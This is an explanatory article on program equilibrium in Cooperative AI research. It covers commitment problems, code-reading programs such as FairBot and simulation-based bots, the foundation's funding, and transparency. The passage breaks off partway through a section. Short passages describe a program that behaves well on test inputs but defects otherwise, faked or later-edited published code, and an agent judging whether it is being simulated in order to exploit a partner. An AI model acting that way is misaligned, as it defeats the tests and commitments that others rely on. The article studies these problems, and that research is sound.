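# Program equilibrium in the Cooperative AI research program

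## Commitment problems and the start of Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is a research program on how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out its agenda. Most of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The program uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One idea it uses is program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that read each other's code before acting, so that "I cooperate if you do" becomes a promise the other side can check. The difficulty with such promises is much older than AI, and game theorists usually explain it with a two-player game.

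### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
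| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defecting and get 4 instead of 3.

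Both players know all the payoffs, and letting them talk beforehand changes nothing. Row can promise to cooperate, but Column knows that Row will still earn an extra point by breaking the promise. Even if Column believed Row, Column would earn an extra point by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues call this a commitment problem, which they define as the inability to make credible threats or promises. They separate it from failures caused by missing or wrong information, and they cite work in international relations arguing that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they face one of these two problems. Commitment problems also arise in everyday commerce, where a buyer may fail to pay or a seller may ship faulty goods. Credit cards and consumer protection law exist partly to make both less of a worry.

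Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) that recent language models also consistently defect in one-shot games of this kind, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

### What the field covers

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, taking what those individuals want as given. They wanted a narrow, problem-based definition because they feared the term would otherwise become hard to distinguish from other names for good AI.

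That last condition separates the field from AI alignment, which tries to give a machine the same goals as its principal, the person or organization it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, with one principal above one agent. Once alignment succeeds, the two have no conflict. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If Row and Column each have a perfectly loyal AI assistant, the two assistants will defect against each other, because defecting serves each user best given the other's choice.

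The authors also thought machine learning researchers had been studying the wrong games. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Using keywords as a rough proxy for a paper's subject, the authors found that 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with about 2 percent in economics and about 4 percent in other multi-agent research.

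They sort the skills that cooperation needs into four capabilities, and they use small games to show where one stops being enough and another has to take over:

- **Understanding** means taking proper account of the consequences of actions and of other agents' behavior, beliefs and preferences. Sometimes two players would both gain from working together and fail only because one has misjudged what the other wants.
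- **Communication** helps where several equilibria exist. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone comes off worst. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to follow through.
- **Commitment** is for cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides understand everything and talk is worthless.
- **Institutions** are the conventions, norms and formal rules around a game. They often work by supplying one of the other three.

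### Promises that bind

A commitment device is anything that binds a player to a later action, either by changing the player's incentives, as a penalty clause does, or by removing options, as when an invading army burns its boats and can no longer retreat.

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only once several agents consent. It is unconditional if it fixes one action, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on some event. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depends on whether commitments are conditional or unconditional.

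Suppose Row commits unconditionally to cooperate, and Column fully believes it. Column can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so Column exploits the commitment and defects. Row gets 0, which is less than the 1 Row would have got without committing.

Now suppose Row commits to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Both then get 3 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, so Column cooperates. Row benefits too, getting 3 instead of 1. The commitment must be binding, because Row could get 4 by defecting once Column has cooperated, and Column will cooperate only if Row can't do that.

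This solution requires Row's commitment to respond to Column's choice, but in the original game the players move without seeing each other's choices. It therefore needs some mechanism that makes Row's action depend on what Column actually does. Another problem arises when both players commit to the rule "cooperate if and only if the other does." The rule is satisfied if both cooperate and also if both defect, so the two commitments alone do not determine which outcome occurs.

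Conditional commitments are also harder to make. A firm can commit unconditionally to a technical standard by adopting it in a way that is costly to undo. A unilateral conditional commitment has to bind its maker to a whole pattern of behavior, and Dafoe and colleagues suspect that this is why most conditional commitment devices in society are multilateral, most notably legal contracts. They give the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States as an exception. Each member state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Together, these conditional promises amount to a joint unconditional commitment.

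As for what can do the binding, apart from simply moving first or destroying one's own options, they list four classes of device.

With **reputation**, a player who defects now risks losing cooperation later. Suppose the players meet again after each round with probability *p*, and Column cooperates until Row defects, then defects forever. Always cooperating gives Row an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting now gives Row 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is one third or more. In a single meeting between strangers, *p* is zero, so reputation fails to support cooperation unless later partners hear what happened.

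With **delegation**, players hand the decision to a trusted third party. This mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating, so both delegating is an equilibrium.

**Contracts** change the payoffs. If both players sign an agreement that fines any defector 2 points, a player gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating, and gets −1 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 point has this effect, but someone has to detect the defection and collect the fine.

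The last class is **hardware**, along with cryptography and smart contracts (agreements that a computer network carries out automatically). Dafoe and colleagues expect these tools to let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments, including conditional ones, to machines without a central authority to enforce them. Code reading also needs a guarantee that the code a player inspected is the code that runs, and trusted hardware could provide it.

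Dafoe and colleagues mention program equilibrium only once in the body of their paper, when discussing the understanding of behavior rather than commitment. They list it with superrationality (the idea that equally rational players should expect to choose alike) as one of the "more radically cooperative solution concepts" that demand even greater mutual understanding. They cite the 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that introduced the term, and cite it again for research on delegation and mediation. They do not explain how one program would read another or why that would make a promise credible, although their discussion of commitment seems to lead directly to this idea. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld gave program equilibrium a fuller treatment within the field in 2023.

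### Threats and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues point out that a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. An example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In their version, both drivers get 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This prevents a crash, but compared with both swerving, it only moves half a point from the driver who swerves to the one who made the commitment.

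Successful cooperation can also hurt people outside it, as when criminals work together or bidders rig an auction. Work in economics and law suggests that pricing algorithms may make collusion between firms more likely even when the firms never communicate. One cannot simply remove coercion from cooperation, because much honest cooperation depends on it. A contract, for example, works because each party accepts punishment for breaking it.

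They hypothesize in reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off on the whole, and they give three reasons. First, cooperation benefits its participants by definition, so any harm has to come from indirect effects, which they think will often be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as chess lessons for both players barely change the balance between them. Third, over biological and cultural history, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

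The argument about canceling looks weakest for commitment. It assumes that both sides gain the skill together, but whoever first learns to make binding threats has an advantage until the others catch up. Even with equal skill, both drivers in Chicken may lock their wheels before noticing that the other has done so, in which case they crash and each gets 0. Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument holds best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. For destructive threats they rely on the less reassuring argument of deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example.

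They also ask whether multilateral devices might favor cooperation over coercion. One reason to think so is that a party to a contract can refuse to sign, whereas a threat doesn't require the victim's consent. But the power to refuse protects only the parties to the contract. The members of a cartel, for example, can all consent to an agreement that harms their customers. The question matters for program equilibrium because each player chooses a conditional commitment unilaterally, and a program can encode a threat as easily as a promise.

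### The Cooperative AI Foundation

A commentary in *Nature* on May 4, 2021 announced a charity to fund this agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. Dafoe and Thore Graepel, another of the 2020 authors, are trustees. Three more of the eight authors are advisers, as is Conitzer. The foundation shares the earlier concern about threats. It wants to fund "differential progress", meaning research that advances skills that raise welfare in a wide range of settings faster than skills that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion. It gives the ability to commit as an example of a skill that can help or harm.

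The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation's *Announcements* page describes the lab's goal as developing a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* reports that the lab also received a $3 million gift from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The same donor provided the foundation's endowment.

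FOCAL is not typical of what the Cooperative AI Foundation funds. The foundation's December 2024 grant list has twelve entries, and a July 2025 update adds five. None of the seventeen summaries mentions program equilibrium or code reading. Most concern topics such as how norms emerge, how language models negotiate, how agents learn alongside each other and how to measure cooperation. Two of the projects relate to commitment. One at Harvard studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others move, and one at Uppsala University is developing ways to measure coercive capabilities in AI. According to its summary, some of these capabilities also make honest commitments more credible.

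The foundation's priorities have since leaned toward testing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating capabilities and propensities relevant to cooperation. It generally ruled out work on aligning one agent with one principal, the vertical problem. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* listing includes incentives for cooperation among AI agents, where program equilibrium presumably fits best, but does not label that area high priority.

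In June 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, in a much larger funding call. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announces up to $10 million for research on large populations of agents that different parties have built and deployed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the call's four priority areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight. Commitment falls under infrastructure, where the funders want researchers to stress-test the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across platforms. Each grant can be up to $1 million, twice what FOCAL received from the foundation. Applications closed in August,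 with decisions due in the autumn. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the call, cites the 2020 agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper among more than a dozen earlier works.

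## Reading each other's code as a conditional commitment

If two players each promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, their promises are consistent with both cooperating or both defecting. Writing the promises as software can also cause infinite recursion if each player's program runs the other's and copies the result. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, which runs Column's again, so neither ever chooses an action.

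Program equilibrium gets around this by making the promise depend on the other player's program instead of their action. Column's action does not exist until Column's program has finished, but the text of that program exists before anything runs. Row can therefore submit a program whose action depends on the text of Column's program, and the condition has a definite meaning even if Column's program also depends on the text of Row's. Each player chooses a program, which then acts without further input from the player.

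### Two agents that are almost aligned

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) include program equilibrium in a wider agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI. They use a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to argue against the hope that careful alignment will make such a theory unnecessary.

In their version, two AI agents provide a service together, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so the overall quality *q* is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about *q*. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus of 4 points if it picked the lower number, or 2 points if the agents tie.

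If both pick 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses one point of quality but raises its bonus from 2 to 4, so it gets 10. An agent gains by undercutting the other in this way at every level above 0, so the game's only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless.

The example would look more like almost perfect alignment if the scale ran to 7,000 instead of 7, because the bonus of 4 would then be trivial next to the quality lost. The argument would still hold, since it requires only that an agent gains by undercutting the other by one step. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the two agents could equally be perfectly aligned with two groups of people whose interests differ slightly.

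They review several ways out of such games: repeating the game, having the players take turns verifiably giving up options, reasoning that a copy of oneself will choose alike, reading each other's code, and using an agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Their example of code reading involves two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away, so neither has to consider future dealings. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 places the same value on cleaning the streets of Town 2.

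If both funds give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean streets. Suppose that AI systems manage the funds and that both systems are open source, perhaps because donors demand it or the funds hope outsiders will find bugs. Each system can then read the code that determines the other's decision.

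### The program game

Conitzer and Oesterheld analyze this situation with a framework from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The framework builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Row submits a program *r* and Column submits a program *c*. Each program receives the other's source code, can also read its own, and returns an action, possibly after drawing random numbers. Write *r*(*c*) for the action that *r* returns after reading *c*. Row's payoff is then *u*(*r*(*c*), *c*(*r*)), where *u* is Row's payoff in the original game, or its average if the programs randomize. The pair (*r*, *c*) is a program equilibrium if no other program *r*′ would give Row more, that is, if there is no *r*′ with

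*u*(*r*′(*c*), *c*(*r*′)) > *u*(*r*(*c*), *c*(*r*)),

and if the same holds for Column. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the designers.

The term *c*(*r*′) separates this game from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where Row can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing Column's action. Here, Column's program reads whatever program Row submits, so a change in Row's program can change Column's action.

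The definition also requires every program to return something. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a simple programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows treating a program that never stops as if it had defected.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the other program's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz proved that two such programs form an equilibrium, though R. Preston McAfee had described the idea in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

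If both designers submit the copy-testing program, the files match and each designer gets 3. If Row submits anything else, the files differ and Column's program defects. Row then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 3, so Row has no reason to deviate, and neither does Column.

This is a conditional commitment that each designer makes alone, without a court or a mediator. It also settles which of the two consistent outcomes occurs, because matching files lead directly to cooperation. However, the designers have to submit exactly the same text. One extra space causes mutual defection. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" does too, although the logic is the same, as Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

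Designers who can talk beforehand could agree on identical code for a toy game, but the two charitable funds may need different code for their different causes. A designer could also list several acceptable programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that people, rather than the program, then have to work out in advance who deserves cooperation. They wanted programs that respond to what the other program does, however its designer wrote it, but that brings back the original loop.

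### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which reasons about the other program without running it. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that is strong enough for reasoning about computer programs.

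FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates. As long as the axioms prove only true things, it never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is much harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95 percent guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

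Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true," then it can prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate." If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate. This follows from their code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, and the two programs find that proof and cooperate.

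This can look like a trick, because the proof seems to come from nowhere. Critch and colleagues sketch where it comes from. Logic allows one to construct a sentence S that amounts to "if there is a proof of S, then both programs cooperate." The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that a proof of S exists.
2. Combining this with S, the system can prove that both programs cooperate.
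3. The programs find a proof of this kind and cooperate.
4. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S asserts, so steps 1 to 3 have proved S.
5. Since there is now a proof of S, both programs cooperate.

The sentence refers to itself, so the proof never has to unroll an endless chain of programs reasoning about programs.

This argument does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. Critch and colleagues also consider a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It sounds friendlier, but two of them defect against each other, because the same argument now yields a proof of defection. Both outcomes were consistent with the original promises, and which one occurs depends on what the programs try to prove. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to make each program search for a proof that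 the other will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one.

FairBot as described is not quite a program, since its search through all possible proofs may never end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited the search to proofs up to a certain length and argued that two such programs still cooperate if their limits, which may differ, are high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, refers to a repaired version of this argument and lists the necessary length as an open problem. A 2026 formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed that the proof-based program cooperates with itself.

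Unlike copy-testing, proof-based cooperation still works when the programs differ in formatting or even in programming language. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

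Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is wise. The cooperator's designer may have chosen at random between it and a program that cooperates only with programs that treat the unconditional cooperator well. In that case, a program that exploits the first would lose the cooperation of the second. How much this matters depends on whether one expects the other programs to have been written strategically.

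A more practical difficulty is that proofs require code one can reason about. If the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, although one can still run it.

### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. The program, called ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

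1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program, with this program's code as its input, and copy whatever it does.

When two of these programs play each other, Row's usually simulates Column's, which usually simulates Row's, and so on. But each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation. The chance of reaching at least *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the process halts with probability 1. Adding these chances over all *n* ≥ 1 gives the expected number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 1 percent. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

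Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation, and the real game is played only once.

To see whether a designer could gain by deviating, it helps to notice that in this Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating always costs a player 1 point and always gives the other player 3. A player who cooperates with probability *p* against one who cooperates with probability *q* therefore expects 1 + 3*q* − *p*. Now let Column keep the simulation-based program while Row submits some other program that cooperates with probability *p*. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, so Row expects

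1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

A program that always defects has *p* = 0 and earns 1 + 3ε, or 1.03 when ε is 1 percent. A program that always cooperates has *p* = 1 and earns 3. If ε is at most 2/3, raising *p* never lowers Row's payoff, so no program can earn more than 3 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Row cannot write a program that cooperates in the simulation and defects in the real game, because the program receives the same input in both cases.

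A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but requires more simulations. At 10 percent, the program needs only 9 simulations on average, but a defector earns 1.3. At 1 percent, a defector earns almost nothing extra, but the program needs 99 simulations on average. Unlike FairBot, this program is sometimes exploited, because it gets 0 instead of 1 against a defector whenever the ε step applies.

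A designer who prefers simulations can still cooperate with one who prefers proofs. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot and the simulation-based program cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulation-based program does too, either at once or by copying FairBot's move. FairBot can prove this from the code, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that the simulation-based program cooperates, so it cooperates as well. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the simulation-based program, which sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that the other program would defect against such a program with high probability. The copy-testing program cooperates with none of these programs.

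This is good evidence that the newer programs are less fragile, but "robust" has no formal definition here. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to see a poster of this work found that strange. It is not obvious how to define it. For example, if the other program cooperates 95 percent of the time, the theory has no general rule for how severely one's own program should respond.

### What programs can sustain

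Programs can support other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by choosing their actions independently, with each allowed to randomize. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, since a player can always defect.

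The proof extends the copy test to any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the programs match, they carry out the agreement. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff.

The agreed outcome need not be fair. Suppose Row's program cooperates 60 percent of the time and Column's always cooperates. The expected payoffs are 3.4 for Row and 1.8 for Column. Column would like to cooperate less, but any change to Column's program would trigger Row's punishment and leave Column with at most 1. The mechanism that makes a promise credible also enforces this lopsided deal, and the theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the designers will reach.

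This proof is fragile because it relies on identical files. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how much of the theorem still holds if programs simulate each other instead. Oesterheld's original program falls well short of the full theorem. It sees only one earlier move, and with three players its simulations can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is nearly two when ε is small.

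Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, does not always help. In one example, Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other, or do nothing. If Players 2 and 3 both give and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If only Player 2 takes the 8 points, Player 2 gets 11. To make this unprofitable, Player 3 has to respond by also taking 8, and Player 1 has to move 3 points away from Player 2, who then ends up with 5. But if Player 1's program simulates only Player 2 and finds that it takes the 8 points, the simulation doesn't show whether Player 2 did so first or is punishing Player 3.

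Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been, then simulates all the players in those rounds. It passes the simulated programs a shortened sequence, so they have fewer rounds to simulate and the process ends. The simulations give each program the whole imaginary history, including who deviated first. With this shared randomness, simulation-based programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

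Without shared randomness, they cannot sustain every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and which ones they can sustain is an open question. A folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the three-player example and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. The limitation matters in games where the effect of one player's action depends on what the others do.

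### The designer and the agent

All of these results are stated from the designers' point of view. The simulation-based program can cooperate without reasoning about why cooperation is a good idea, because its designer has already done that reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld raise the objection that their own approach requires rational designers and does not address how an agent should learn or reason for itself.

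They illustrate the agent's side with a different game. Player 1 can give $10 to Player 2, who receives triple that amount and can return any part of it. Ordinarily Player 2 has no reason to return anything, so Player 1 gives nothing. But suppose Player 2 is an AI agent that has just received $30 and knows that Player 1 may have simulated it beforehand. If this is the simulation, promising a good return will persuade Player 1 to give real money. If this is the real game, the agent does better by keeping everything. To decide, it needs to know how likely it is to be in the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate this probability.

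Conitzer and Oesterheld respond to the objection by arguing that the designers' point of view may be appropriate, since people do occupy that position. The reply is reasonable, but it requires a lot of the designers. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the outcome of even one game between their programs, and most of the computer scientists they asked could not. Conitzer and Oesterheld also don't think their reply settles the matter. They write that a learning system would ideally figure out on its own that it can use something like the simulation-based program.

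## How much transparency a commitment needs

In the program game, each program receives the other's true source code, that code chooses the action, and neither designer can replace it in between. Outside the theory, designers have to establish all of this themselves. Inspection makes a promise credible only under three conditions:

- The other side can read the program and tell how it will act.
- The program that the other side reads is the one that will run.
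- Nobody can change the program after the other side has read it.

Publishing source code meets at most the first condition. Suppose both players publish the copy-testing program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but Row runs a program that always defects. Column's program finds that the published files match and cooperates, so Row gets 4 instead of 3. Row can get the same result by publishing its real program and editing it later. Either way, the published code binds Row no more than a spoken promise would. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) mentions both fake code and later changes as limits of any approach that relies on the other side's code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists later changes among the difficulties of program equilibrium.

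Trusted hardware can show which program is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, like the one where a phone keeps its cryptographic keys. It can issue a remote attestation, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as proof that the expected program is running rather than a modified one, even though the other side cannot inspect the machine. Row could still switch the machine off and act some other way, so the players need an arrangement in which only actions with an attestation count. They could instead use a smart contract, because the network that runs it also stores its code. Row cannot quietly replace that code unless the contract allows upgrades, and Column can check whether it does.

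*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that if Row's code is secret, attestation shows Column only that some program ran correctly. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, could establish that a secret program has a desirable property, but not that Row is running that program. The survey's solution is to tie an audit of the secret code to the code's hash, a short fingerprint that the attestation also contains. Column can then rely on the audit without reading the code.

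### Replacing the code with a belief

An audit tells Column something about Row's program, but much less than the full code would. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, ask how much a program has to learn about the other for cooperation to survive. In their model, the designers choose from a finite list of programs that both know. Each program receives a belief about which program the other designer chose, instead of that program's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on the list.

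A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always puts probability 1 on the program actually submitted, the result is the ordinary program game. If every program produces the same belief, the belief gives no information about which program was submitted, and the result is the original game.

Between these extremes, the important question is whether a player can change what their program does without changing the belief it produces. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if this is always possible. For any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, the list must contain a program that produces the same belief as the original and takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the Nash equilibria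 of the original game. The theorem covers pure equilibria, in which neither player randomizes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let τ(*r*) be the belief that Column's program receives when Row submits *r*, and suppose that *r* and Column's program *c* both cooperate. Row can replace *r* with a program *r*′ that defects on the belief it receives about *c*, but for which τ(*r*′) = τ(*r*). Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. Row now gets 4 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium. If Row had been cooperating with a defector, the same swap would raise Row's payoff from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome.

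Even extensive information about Row's program, such as who wrote it and how long it is, does not help Column's program if the same information also fits a program that defects. Testing has a similar weakness. If Column can only observe Row's program on certain test inputs, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program cannot tell the real situation from a test.

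### Measuring the effect of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs. Two always take the same action, four simulate the other program against simple opponents, and two search for proofs, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each payoff is 1 point lower than the one used here, which doesn't affect any player's choices.

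Since the programs now receive beliefs, each one applies its usual rule to every program on the list. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a cutoff, which the researchers call the caution level. At 0.8, for example, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be facing a program it would cooperate with.

The beliefs give more probability to programs that resemble the one submitted. Two programs count as similar if they act alike against most of the eight, in one version, or if their code has a similar structure, in the other. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

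At each setting they computed the equilibria and simulated replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals based on behavior | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
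| Signals based on code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Every simulated population at or above the same thresholds ended in full cooperation, and none below them did. Most settings below the thresholds led to mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges the populations kept cycling, with mutual cooperation about 20 percent of the time. At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, and the FairBot-like program survived in every one.

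The thresholds probably don't apply in other settings. The values of 1 in the last column follow from the design, because below full transparency every belief assigns some probability to the program that always defects. The equilibria also hold only against deviations to the other programs on the list. When the researchers added two programs, each designed to defect against one particular proof-based program, the share of populations that reached full cooperation at full transparency fell from 100 to 97.5 percent.

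Some of the results also depend on whether a program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's equally long search will fail, which is an open question in logic. The figures above assume that it cannot. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, and increasing transparency beyond one of those ranges could remove a cooperative equilibrium.

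The team also formalized the theory in Lean, including the proof system, the programs and the outcomes when they meet. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalization settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs and shows how the other nine depend on the open question. It also settles what happens when the length-limited FairBot meets the variant that cooperates unless it can prove defection, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates.

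### Knowing only how similar the programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program receives only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they come from the same code base.

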